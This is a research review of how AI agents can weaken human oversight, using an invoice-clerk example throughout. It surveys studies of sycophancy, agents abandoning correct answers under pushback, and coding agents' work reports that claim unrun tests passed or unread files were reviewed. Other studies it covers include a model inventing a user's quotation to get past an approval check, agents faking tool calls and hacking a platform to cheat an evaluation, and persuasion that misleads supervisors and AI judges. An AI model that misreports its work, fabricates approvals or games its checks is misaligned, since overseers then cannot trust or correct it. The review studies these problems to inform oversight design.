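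*Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) reports the clearest loss of trust from agreeing with users. In the study, 100 people answered three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half used standard ChatGPT and half used a version instructed to agree with whatever they said. They had to consult the model on the first question but could choose whether to consult it on the other two. With standard ChatGPT, 94 percent consulted the model and followed its answer all three times, compared with 58 percent with the sycophantic version. Stated trust rose among people using standard ChatGPT and fell among those using the sycophantic version.

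The agreement was deliberately extreme, and most participants knew chatbots well enough to find it odd. Carro also showed half of each group the correct answers during the task. In the sycophantic group, stated trust fell by a statistically significant amount only among people who saw those answers. The others often complained in their comments about the model's constant agreement, but their average trust scores changed too little to rule out chance. Seeing the correct answers may therefore explain much of the fall in trust.

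Some users also test chatbots for sycophancy on their own. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users proposed business ideas they knew were bad, to see whether the chatbot would object. Others pretended to be someone else, compared its answers with those of another chatbot or a book, or noticed that it reversed itself when they rephrased a question. Many became distrustful or wrote instructions asking for criticism. Others welcomed the affirmation, particularly when they were isolated or dealing with trauma.

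These posts show how people catch sycophancy, but not how often, because people who miss it have nothing to post. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues called the AI "objective" or "fair" about as often when it had taken their side as when it had not. Du and colleagues add that sycophancy is harder to catch when a chatbot flatters one person in private, as it usually does. When an employee flatters a manager in a meeting, coworkers can see it and may ridicule it. If only the clerk reads the invoice agent's messages, nobody else can point out the flattery.

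### Warmer models make more mistakes

Training an agent to be friendlier may raise its error rate, which the invoice example treated as unaffected by flattery. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the AI's replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer while keeping their content. They trained five models, from the small Llama-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and tested them on medical questions, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

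The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average, though the paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points. The gap grew to 11 points when users stated a false belief. It was about 12 points when users said they were sad, compared with 7 for the same questions without personal context.

Several checks suggest that warmth caused the loss of accuracy. When the researchers trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. Instructing these two models to be warm, without training them, also reduced accuracy, but the effect was weaker and less consistent. The warm models refused harmful requests as often as the originals, and all but the smallest kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. In Naveed and Fain's later study, the soft-sycophantic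 persona also matched the baseline on general knowledge but did worse under pressure. That persona was also instructed to be agreeable, so its results can't isolate the effect of warmth. In both studies, a developer who ran only the standard tests would have missed the problem.

The warmth study had no human participants, so it can't show whether people trust the warmer, less accurate models more. In the first experiment by Cheng and colleagues, a warm style alone had no significant effect on trust. Developers who train an agent to be warm may therefore make it less accurate without making people trust it more.

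### When the supervisor pushes back

Agents often work over many turns with feedback, which gives them more opportunities to give in. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, August 2026) reports that this makes sycophancy worse. Scaffolding is the structure around a model that lets it work in steps, such as feedback loops and rounds of revision. Six models judged whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. They either answered once or answered and then received one of three follow-ups: "Are you sure?", a flat contradiction from the user, or a request to list reasons for and against and decide again.

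Asking "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11 percent of the answers, although the question contained no information. Contradicting the models changed 15 to 34 percent, and average accuracy was 6.3 points lower than with a single answer. Models with extended reasoning, such as OpenAI's o3, were not significantly better than the others at resisting this pressure.

The evidence for the headline claim is weak. Jittham measures the growth of sycophancy by the share of reviews that the models called genuine, and reports an average rise of 12.8 points under contradiction, but the paper's results for the six models average about 11.2. More importantly, the user contradicted whatever the model had said, so a model that gave in would sometimes switch to "genuine" and sometimes to "fake". The share of changed answers is a better measure of giving in, but those figures are also inconsistent. According to the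 paper, contradiction turned 19.4 percent of all answers from right to wrong and about 6 percent from wrong to right. This should have lowered accuracy by about 13 points, unless the models' first answers were much better in that condition.

The models also used no tools and did nothing but judge reviews, and all of them are well behind current models. The study supports the narrower conclusion that these older models often abandoned correct answers when a user objected. That still matters for supervision, because a clerk may treat asking "Are you sure this isn't a duplicate?" as a check. If the agent then changes its answer, the clerk has learned little about whether the invoice is a duplicate. Comparing it with earlier invoices would be more reliable.

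### From stated trust to fewer checks

These studies recorded what people thought of a conversation, whether they wanted another one and, in Carro's experiment, whether they consulted the model and followed its answer. None of them gave people an agent's actions to check, so they can't show whether a clerk who enjoys talking to the invoice agent will open fewer orders.

Carro's results show how far people's statements about a model can diverge from their behaviour. Among the people who had the sycophantic model and never saw the correct answers, 16 consulted it and followed it on all three questions, yet 15 of those 16 said its answers were neither reliable nor accurate. They may have relied on the model without trusting it, but a simpler explanation is that they could have just been keeping their own answers, because the model repeated whatever answer people had given.

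A low trust score doesn't guarantee that a user is judging independently either. In the second experiment by Cheng and colleagues, some participants thought a person had written the reply and others thought an AI had. The second group trusted the writer less, but the reply's support convinced them just as strongly that they were in the right.

The earlier survey of knowledge workers suggests that checking depends more on confidence that the AI can do the task than on general trust in it. Cheng and colleagues came close to measuring this confidence with some of their questions, which asked participants whether the AI was capable, dependable, consistent and meticulous. Ratings on these questions rose by 6 to 8 percent when the AI took the participants' side. But the AI was giving advice about personal conflicts, and a clerk who finds an agent understanding may not believe that it reads foreign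 invoices correctly.

A direct test would give each clerk one of two agents that process the same payments and make the same errors. One agent would go along with the clerk's mistaken remarks, and the other would politely correct them. The researchers would count how many payment orders the clerks opened to check, and ask about trust separately. The test would have to run long enough for the clerks to find out who had been right. They might well check the agent that corrects them more often at first, but those checks would also show them that its corrections were right.

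## Do agents' accounts of their work match what they did?

A clerk who doesn't open the payment orders can still read the agent's end-of-day report, in which the agent might write that it paid 212 invoices and matched every one to its order. On a long task, this report is often the main thing a supervisor reads before deciding what to check, so the agent writes much of the evidence on which the firm trusts it. Such reports can be false, as when the simulated booking assistant reported bookings it had failed to make. Coding agents allow a broader test because the software that runs them logs every command and file edit, which researchers can compare with the agent's report.

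### How much of the work agents report

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares agents' accounts of their work with logs of their actions in SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. Most used Claude Code. The researchers used a language model to split the agent's last message in each session into claims. They matched each claim to an action in the log, using file names or commands where possible and a model's judgement otherwise.

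In the 5,115 sessions with both records, the last message mentioned 9.4 percent of the agent's actions on average. The researchers also gave a model only this message and asked it to reconstruct the types of action the agent had taken, such as reading files or running commands. Its reconstruction scored about 20 percent against the log, on a measure that penalises both missing and invented actions.

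These figures mostly confirm that final reports are short, so they are less worrying than they sound. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical last message made four claims. The method matched each claim to at most one action, so even a good report with four claims could cover no more than 7 percent of the actions. A clerk would not want a report that listed every file the agent opened. The agents also wrote about seven messages per session, so they may have described some of the work earlier.

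Its null results are more useful. The last message was no less informative when the agent had strayed from its stated plan, and straying did not predict whether the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. According to the paper's abstract, the share of actions left out of reports also did not depend on later corrections, but the detailed results show that it was about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions whose code the developer later corrected. That difference is far too small for a supervisor to use as a warning.

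Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the further an agent had strayed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log. Part of this correlation is built into the measure. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, anything in its report that matches the plan also matches the log, so the report can't resemble the plan more than it resembles the log.

Agents' reports can leave out much of what a supervisor needs to know. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 4,799 questions about the state of 37 coding tasks. Readers with the full record could answer 92.7 percent of them, while readers with only the agents' reports could answer 52 percent. The gap was still about 35 percentage points at the end of 30 tasks in which the agent had verifiably fixed the problem. Rewriting the reports at the same length, using the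 full record, raised the share of questions readers could answer by about eight points, so some of the gap comes from poor choices about what to include. Much of the rest probably arises because the reports are short.

The agents themselves answered 93.6 percent of the questions, which suggests that they weren't hiding much. But a clerk has to know what to ask. If an agent fails twice to pay a supplier before succeeding, and reports only the success, the clerk has no reason to ask about the failures.

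### False and unsupported claims

Leaving out a failed attempt is different from reporting a success that never happened. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model judge whether the log supported each of the agents' claims, and it rated 35.3 percent as unsupported. When they checked 99 of its judgments by hand, they agreed with only 56 percent and found that the model had accepted far too many unsupported claims, so they drew no conclusion from the rate.

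The claims Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked by hand are still informative. One agent reported that all tests passed, although it had searched the test files without running them. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared repository, but its log contained no such command. Others gave figures, such as 62 new tests, that could not be confirmed from the log. The researchers think the agents may well have believed some of these claims.

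*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides a more reliable rate from the same collection of sessions. One researcher compared 435 reports with the records of the work, and another verified the results. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent of the reports, and three or more in 13 percent. The unsupported claims went further than the evidence, but some may have been true.

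Yang and colleagues separately analysed 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. Of these, 69 percent overstated what the agent had achieved, often alongside real work. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had pushed the result to the wrong repository. Another reported that a service was "deployed and healthy" when the healthy version was the old one. A supervisor who spot-checked either report would have found real tests or a working service, and might have trusted the rest. The analysis covers only mistakes that users noticed, and the ones they missed may look different.

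*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents admit to unfinished work. The researchers gave 12 models five review tasks, such as deciding whether a payments service was ready for release. All the files would have fit in each model's context window (the text it can take in at once), and the instructions asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared only in that file.

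Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 68 percent of the 1,140 runs. In 53 percent of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have read everything. It didn't mention the gap in another 27 percent, and admitted it in only 20 percent. The share of incomplete reviews that misled the reader, by a false claim or by silence, ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6-luna. More capable models were no more honest about incomplete reviews. When agents had to delegate work to subagents, they covered more files, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

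Each task contained planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of them, compared with 32 percent for agents that had read at least part of every file. But Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims. Their figures show what can happen on long, tedious reviews and would overstate the problem for a typical request.

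### What Anthropic and OpenAI measure

AI companies now track this behaviour and publish some of the results in system cards, the safety and capability reports released with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, includes a measure of "lying about its own work". An automated classifier looks for training episodes in which the model's final report contradicts what it did. On a shared set of tasks, it flagged 0.59 percent of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, the oldest model compared, and 0.18 percent for Mythos 5.1. The rates for other recent models were between 0.16 and 0.30 percent, so most of the improvement came before this release.

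Other Anthropic tests show progress. In simulated scenarios, Mythos 5.1 falsely claimed to have finished a task less often than earlier models. In one test, the earlier Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of code in 4.6 percent of cases, compared with 65.2 percent for Sonnet 4.6, according to a summary of Anthropic's Fable 5 card by the technology firm Digital Applied (2026).

Mythos 5.1 did much worse at disclosing when it had used an existing solution. Anthropic gave it coding tasks whose solutions were already in the files, and 70 percent of the time it used the leaked solution without telling the user. It did this less often than Opus 5, but was not clearly better than several other models. A user would probably conclude that the model could solve such problems by itself, and might check its work less carefully on the next one.

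OpenAI's published figures are harder to interpret. Smyth and colleagues note that the company's system card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding work. In OpenAI's coding tests, GPT-5.6 was also more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But this category covers much more than overstated success, so false reports of success could have fallen by more or less than half.

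Newer models can still misdescribe their work. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 rarely cheated on most of a set of tests designed to tempt it. Closer inspection showed that it had sometimes described its solutions as using different numbers from those in its code, which hid what the code did. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Some models also behave differently when they think someone is testing them, so good test results may not carry over to ordinary work.

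The published rates differ enormously, mainly because researchers count different things:

| Source | Kind of work | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Training tasks, Mythos 5.1 | Final report clearly contradicts the model's actions | 0.18% of episodes |
| Yang and colleagues | Developers' own projects | At least one false or unsupported claim | 37% of reports |
| Smyth and colleagues | Demanding file reviews | Agent claims full coverage or doesn't mention the gap | 80% of incomplete reviews, 55% of all |
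| Anthropic | Coding tasks with leaked solutions, Mythos 5.1 | Model uses the solution without telling the user | 70% |

Anthropic designed its classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, so the 0.18 percent figure is more useful for tracking a trend than for estimating how often reports mislead people. Yang and colleagues' definition is closer to what a supervisor needs. If the invoice agent reports that all payments are correct when it has only confirmed that they went through, the clerk may skip a necessary check, even though no single action in the log contradicts the report.

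### Summaries and honest mistakes

The most innocent explanation is that agents leave things out when they summarise. This fits the short reports in SWE-chat and the agents' willingness to answer Xu and colleagues' questions, but it does not explain claims about tests that never ran.

Honest mistakes could explain some of those, and even why the mistakes are mostly false claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which AI agents build other agents, found nine final reports that the records contradicted, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure was contradicted. Bias could explain this pattern, but so could honest mistakes, because an agent that knows its work is unfinished can keep going, while one that wrongly thinks it has finished will stop and report success.

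Honest mistakes explain the file reviews less well. An agent that has read 99 files out of 100 might lose track of the last one, but this kind of mistake should become less likely as more files are left unread. Smyth and colleagues found that agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

### Training that rewards looking successful

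Another possibility is that training favours reports that look good, as it did with the booking assistant. An agent that admits to skipping work may score lower than one that claims to have finished.

In the best-known experiment on this question, Jiaxin Wen and others used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). People then had a few minutes to judge whether each answer was correct.

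After the training, people approved more answers, but the answers were not necessarily more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 points for the programs. Overall, people misjudged 45.7 percent of the programs, up from 31.3 percent. They also became more confident in their wrong judgments.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward based on whether the answer was actually correct, and these models misled people far less often when they were wrong. This is the strongest evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem, because the researchers varied the reward. But the models are now old, the judges had little time, and the models were defending answers rather than reporting what they had done.

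Later evidence, though less direct, ties the explanation more closely to agents' reports. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. The company then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after this change, still misled the reader in 94 percent of their incomplete file reviews. The training may have worked on plainly impossible tasks without carrying over to tasks that are merely tedious.

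Smyth and colleagues suggest that training could also produce false reports without ever rewarding one. If the training tasks were easy enough that models always did what they reported, nothing in training would have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. The difference would appear only later, on work long enough for the model to cut corners. The researchers did not test either explanation.

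### Strategic self-presentation

The most worrying possibility is that an agent knows its report is false and writes it to influence the reader. Anthropic has some evidence of such knowledge. In one session, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the second of two strategies "wins decisively" in its runs, although it had no way to run code. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and the translation included "never actually ran it in the session".

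This example can't show how common such fabrication is, because Anthropic mostly examined transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged. The translation may also be inaccurate. A model can also represent a claim as false without planning to deceive anyone. For example, testing notes usually contain results, so a model that has learned to write convincing notes may make some up.

Agents have also falsified records to get past a specific check, which looks more deliberate. When a deletion required the user's explicit approval, Fable 5.1 made up a quotation from the user. Anthropic found such attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs it monitored. Smyth and colleagues describe a larger case, in which OpenAI's agents hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. The evaluation organisation METR investigated the case. The agents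 expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls.

These agents were trying to finish a task or earn a score. Neither case shows an agent building a supervisor's trust in order to face fewer checks later. Most of the false reports in developers' sessions could also have a more ordinary cause.

### How to tell the explanations apart

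The explanations can each be true of different reports, and they can all be true of the same report, since training could reward an agent for reporting strategically. Experiments could still show how much each contributes.

To test whether an agent's omissions are just ordinary summarising, researchers could plant equally important good and bad surprises in a task, such as an extra bug the agent can fix and a test it can't get to pass. An agent that is only being brief should leave out both about equally often. If it tends to report the fix and omit the failed test, brevity doesn't fully explain the omissions.

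Researchers could test the effect of training by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, with one copy's grader seeing only the final report and the other's also seeing the log. If the copy graded on the report alone made more false claims about equally incomplete work, the grading would be the likely cause. This would extend Wen and colleagues' comparison to agents that report on their own actions.

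If an agent misreports its work strategically, its reports should change with what its supervisor can check. Researchers could tell the agent in some runs that the supervisor will compare its report with the log, and in others that the supervisor will see only the report. A fixed habit of overclaiming would produce similar reports in both. Overclaiming only when the supervisor couldn't catch it would point to strategy, but the agent might also have learned from past graders to be careful whenever someone mentions a log. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to describe a kind of check that the agent had never met in training, so that it had to work out which false claims the check would expose.

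## How far can a model's arguments move a supervisor's judgement?

Suppose the clerk suspects that an invoice is a duplicate. A sycophantic agent would agree, whatever the records showed. An agent practising impression management could leave the matter out of its report. An agent could also try to change the clerk's mind by arguing that the two invoices are for separate deliveries. This is persuasion, which *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes as communication that shapes, reinforces or changes people's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour.

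Persuasion can be honest. If there really were two deliveries, the clerk should be persuaded. Persuasion becomes a problem for supervision if people accept a model's wrong arguments about as readily as its right ones.

### Changing political opinions

The largest experiments are about politics. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 people in the UK to discuss political issues with language models instructed to argue for a particular position, using 19 models and 707 issues in total. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and in an average condition the model moved their rating by about 9 points.

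Larger models were more persuasive, but training and instructions made more difference. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points in persuasive effect, while the researchers estimate that ten times more computing power would add only 1.6. They also trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then used it to choose each reply from at least 12 candidates. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Post-training, which shapes how an already trained language model responds, increased persuasiveness by up to 51 percent.

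Of the instructions given to the model, telling it to use facts and evidence worked best. This moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than a point.

The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and rated 81 percent as accurate. But accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the newer GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making the models persuasive, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. A developer who trained an agent to convince its supervisors might therefore make it less accurate, even though the errors would not make it more convincing.

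Language models have also been more persuasive than skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared them with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses. The debaters moved people's views by 8.3 points, and the models moved them by 4.6 points more.

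The models' advantage seems to come from volume. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to the debaters' length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones. People's suspicion that the other side had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false.

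Models can change what people do as well as what they think. In the same study, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to a model raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizable effects on behaviour. But according to Hackenburg and colleagues, effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated, and the fact-filled conversations that change opinions most are less effective at getting people to act. So a firm couldn't safely predict what its clerks will approve from how far an agent has shifted their opinions.

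### Arguing for right and wrong answers

Whether a payment matches its order is a question with a correct answer, which political questions seldom have. The experiments by Liu and colleagues are closer to the payment case. Their 888 quiz takers answered ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, and the rest chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for successful persuasion. This partner argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others.

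| Quiz taker's partner | Correct answers when the partner argued for the right one | Correct answers when the partner argued for the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Paid person | 78% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 55% |

People who worked alone got 70 percent right. Compared with that baseline, Claude raised accuracy more than a paid person did when arguing for right answers, and lowered it about twice as much as one did when arguing for wrong answers. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 was significantly more persuasive than the paid people from the first study only when it argued for wrong answers.

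The quiz takers could still often tell good arguments from bad ones. They followed Claude 89 percent of the time when it was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. Claude's advantage over human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by about a point per question, mostly because people grew more resistant to its wrong answers. Quiz takers who had stayed at least 80 percent confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it later followed Claude about 60 percent of the time, down from 73 percent. But people have to know the subject well enough to notice the model's mistakes, and a clerk who can't read a foreign contract may never notice them.

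### Length, confidence and fluency

The way a model explains an answer affects whether people believe it, even without a debate. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from three models and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Most participants lacked the expertise to judge the answers themselves, so they had to rely largely on the explanations.

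The researchers measured how often a correct answer received a higher confidence rating than a wrong one, where 50 percent is chance. The probabilities the models assigned to their own answers scored about 75 to 78 percent. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 59 to 60 percent, so they missed most of the models' information about which answers were doubtful.

The wording of an explanation strongly affected how much people believed the answer. They believed it most when the explanation began with "I am sure", less with "I am somewhat sure", and least with "I am not sure". Longer explanations also raised people's confidence but did not help them pick out the wrong answers. People's judgements were more accurate in the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Confident language is therefore useful if the model reserves it for answers that are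 probably right.

These models are old, but *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports the same problem in other models and in languages other than English. But the most confident wording may not always be the most convincing. The same paper cites a study in which people's trust increased when a model expressed medium uncertainty.

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives users a much longer text to judge. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether this helps. They gave high school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with a model's answers, half of which were wrong, and paid a bonus for judging the answers correctly. The acceptance rates below follow from their results:

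| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, reasoning and one-sided arguments each made people accept about 15 percentage points more of the right answers, but only 2 to 5 points more of the wrong ones. This supports a milder conclusion than the one they draw, which is that both persuade people whether or not the answer is right. With 25 people in each group, the smaller differences could easily be chance, and so could the apparent benefit of seeing both sides. Still, people who saw the full reasoning accepted more than half of the wrong answers, so it was a poor substitute for being able to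 check them.

People may also read an explanation less critically when they agree with its conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants' trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's verdict, even when its reasoning contained errors. Those who agreed were also less likely to notice the errors. An invoice agent's explanation might therefore get the least scrutiny when the clerk already wants to approve the payment.

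Even warnings about a model's uncertainty can make people rely on it more. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested several ways of showing people where a model was uncertain. Marking individual words made people agree with the model more, without making them better at detecting errors. Marking the relationships stated in an answer led them to click fewer links and run fewer web searches. The second result is especially relevant to supervision because it concerns how much people check. They seem to have used the model's account of its own uncertainty in place of outside evidence.

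### From quiz takers to supervisors

A clerk has advantages that most of these participants lacked. The clerk can open the orders, has a job to lose if the payments go wrong, and works with the same agent for months. Much of the persuasion research is also narrow, concentrating on public policy and on people in the US and UK, as *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes. None of the experiments described here had a model argue that its supervisor should check it less.

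Repeated contact with a model protects people only if they find out when it was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with psychology students, who discussed five reasoning questions with GPT-4.5. In one experiment, the model argued for the right answer in either all or none of the first four conversations. The fifth question was one the student had answered correctly with about 95 percent confidence, and the model argued for the wrong answer.

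| | Persuaded by a model that had been right four times | Persuaded by a model that had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not see the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the bottom row is not statistically significant. Students apparently learned nothing useful from four conversations with a model that was always wrong unless they were given the correct answers. Having the answers taught them to resist that model, but it also made students easy to mislead if the model had a good record. A supervisor who has confirmed an agent's work many times could be similarly easy to mislead when the agent eventually makes a bad argument.

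The arguments also mattered, since a conversation persuaded 42 percent of students in the last round, while a bare statement of the supposedly correct answer persuaded 17 percent. Students did worse on questions where they had been unsure. In an earlier experiment without feedback, a model that had been wrong four times persuaded 89 percent of students. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with persuading students, so an agent may combine argument with sycophancy.

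The students had little at stake, which limits the comparison with a clerk who is responsible for a firm's money. Liu and colleagues paid people small bonuses for correct answers, and a model still misled many of them, but no experiment here tested stakes as large as the clerk's.

Access to an agent's records is a more obvious safeguard, but reading them isn't an independent check if the agent wrote them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, in which people supervised a web-browsing agent and could see its steps. One participant tried to add garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The agent's log, its own description of what it had done, listed all three items in the basket. The participant believed it, but the browser showed only two.

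When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. They found fewer errors with a flowchart of the process than with either of the other two displays tested. The researchers then built a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. These samples are too small to estimate how common the problem is. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a review of research on oversight, describes similar shortcuts among experienced developers, who treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do.

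Professional knowledge doesn't remove the difficulty either. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to review assertions, which are lines of code that test whether a function's result is right. The programmers judged 74 percent of the correct assertions accurately but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Explanations written by a model did not help overall. Inaccurate or incomplete explanations led to worse judgements than accurate ones, yet they raised programmers' confidence from 3.99 out of 5 with no explanation to 4.25.

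Reviewers may not notice this influence. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), engineers gave 306 reasons for accepting or rejecting changes to code, and only about 3 percent concerned the AI. The engineers mostly cited qualities of the code, such as readability. The AI's explanations may have had little effect, but people can also adopt an argument and remember it as their own opinion. A firm therefore could not tell whether an agent's arguments had swayed its clerks by asking them why they approved a payment.

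### Persuading an AI judge

A firm might hand the reviewing to another model, which won't tire of long reports, but models that judge agents' work can also be persuaded. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) varied web agents' written reasoning while keeping their actions and screenshots the same, then compared the judges' verdicts. Misleading reasoning made the judges pass many more failed runs, nearly twice as many in the worst cases. Warning the judges not to rely on the reasoning helped but didn't solve the problem.

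These judges had evidence that contradicted the agent but gave it too little weight. The effect varied considerably between judges, and those better at interpreting images tended to be less affected. All of these judges are now old models, and current ones may do better.

Letting a judge gather its own evidence should help, but the judge may still defer to someone else's opinion. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), an AI judge queried a database and found that an agent had completed its task. The judge had also been told that an expert had verified the opposite. It acknowledged that the evidence strongly indicated success, but deferred to the expert and recorded a failure. One example can't show how often this happens, and the misleading claim did not come from the agent. But an agent that could attribute its own claims to an expert might benefit from the same weakness.

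### Small effects and good arguments

There is good reason to doubt that models can move people this much in everyday life. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. For some, it quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's by 0.36. On a yes-or-no measure, support shifted by about 1 percentage point in the first group and about 21 in the second.

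The hidden persuasion had few opportunities to work. Even after the researchers added features that steered users towards economic topics, 40 percent of the people assigned to it never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. An invoice agent has more opportunities, since nearly everything it writes to the clerk concerns the payments the clerk has to judge. It might meet more resistance if it openly argued for fewer checks, because the clerk would recognise what it was doing.

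Persuasion also fades. In the 2025 political experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, the models' average effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. Fading should limit the damage to a clerk's general opinion of an agent, provided the agent doesn't keep arguing. It doesn't protect a single approval, because the payment may leave the firm's account the same day.

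Models are not always more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that results varied widely and that context explained much of the variation. Context also matters when applying the 2026 comparison with debaters to supervision, because debating an issue for 14 minutes, the typical length in that study, is unlike glancing at a permission request.

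The strongest defence of persuasion is that it often improves people's judgement. Most of the claims in the 2025 political experiments were accurate, and Claude raised quiz takers' scores by 12 percentage points when it argued for correct answers. A clerk who refused to listen to the invoice agent would reject some legitimate payments.

An argument's persuasiveness matters less than how easily the clerk can test it. If the agent says that two similar invoices are for separate deliveries and links to both delivery notes, the clerk can open them and check. Thirty plausible claims about the supplier's billing habits might be just as convincing but would take all morning to check. *HANSEL* (2026) tested a tool that lets people inspect the evidence behind a web agent's answers. When the agent was wrong, people submitted the right answer 68 percent of the time with the tool and 61 percent without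 it.

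## Can a trust signal be made harder for the agent to shape?

An agent can't persuade a reviewer that never reads its arguments. The automated check in Claude Code, which caught 89 percent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's tester study, relies on this. Software first strips out the agent's messages, its descriptions of its own commands and the output of its tools. The check receives only what the user wrote and the commands themselves, which it judges by their effects. For example, if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the check reads the script.

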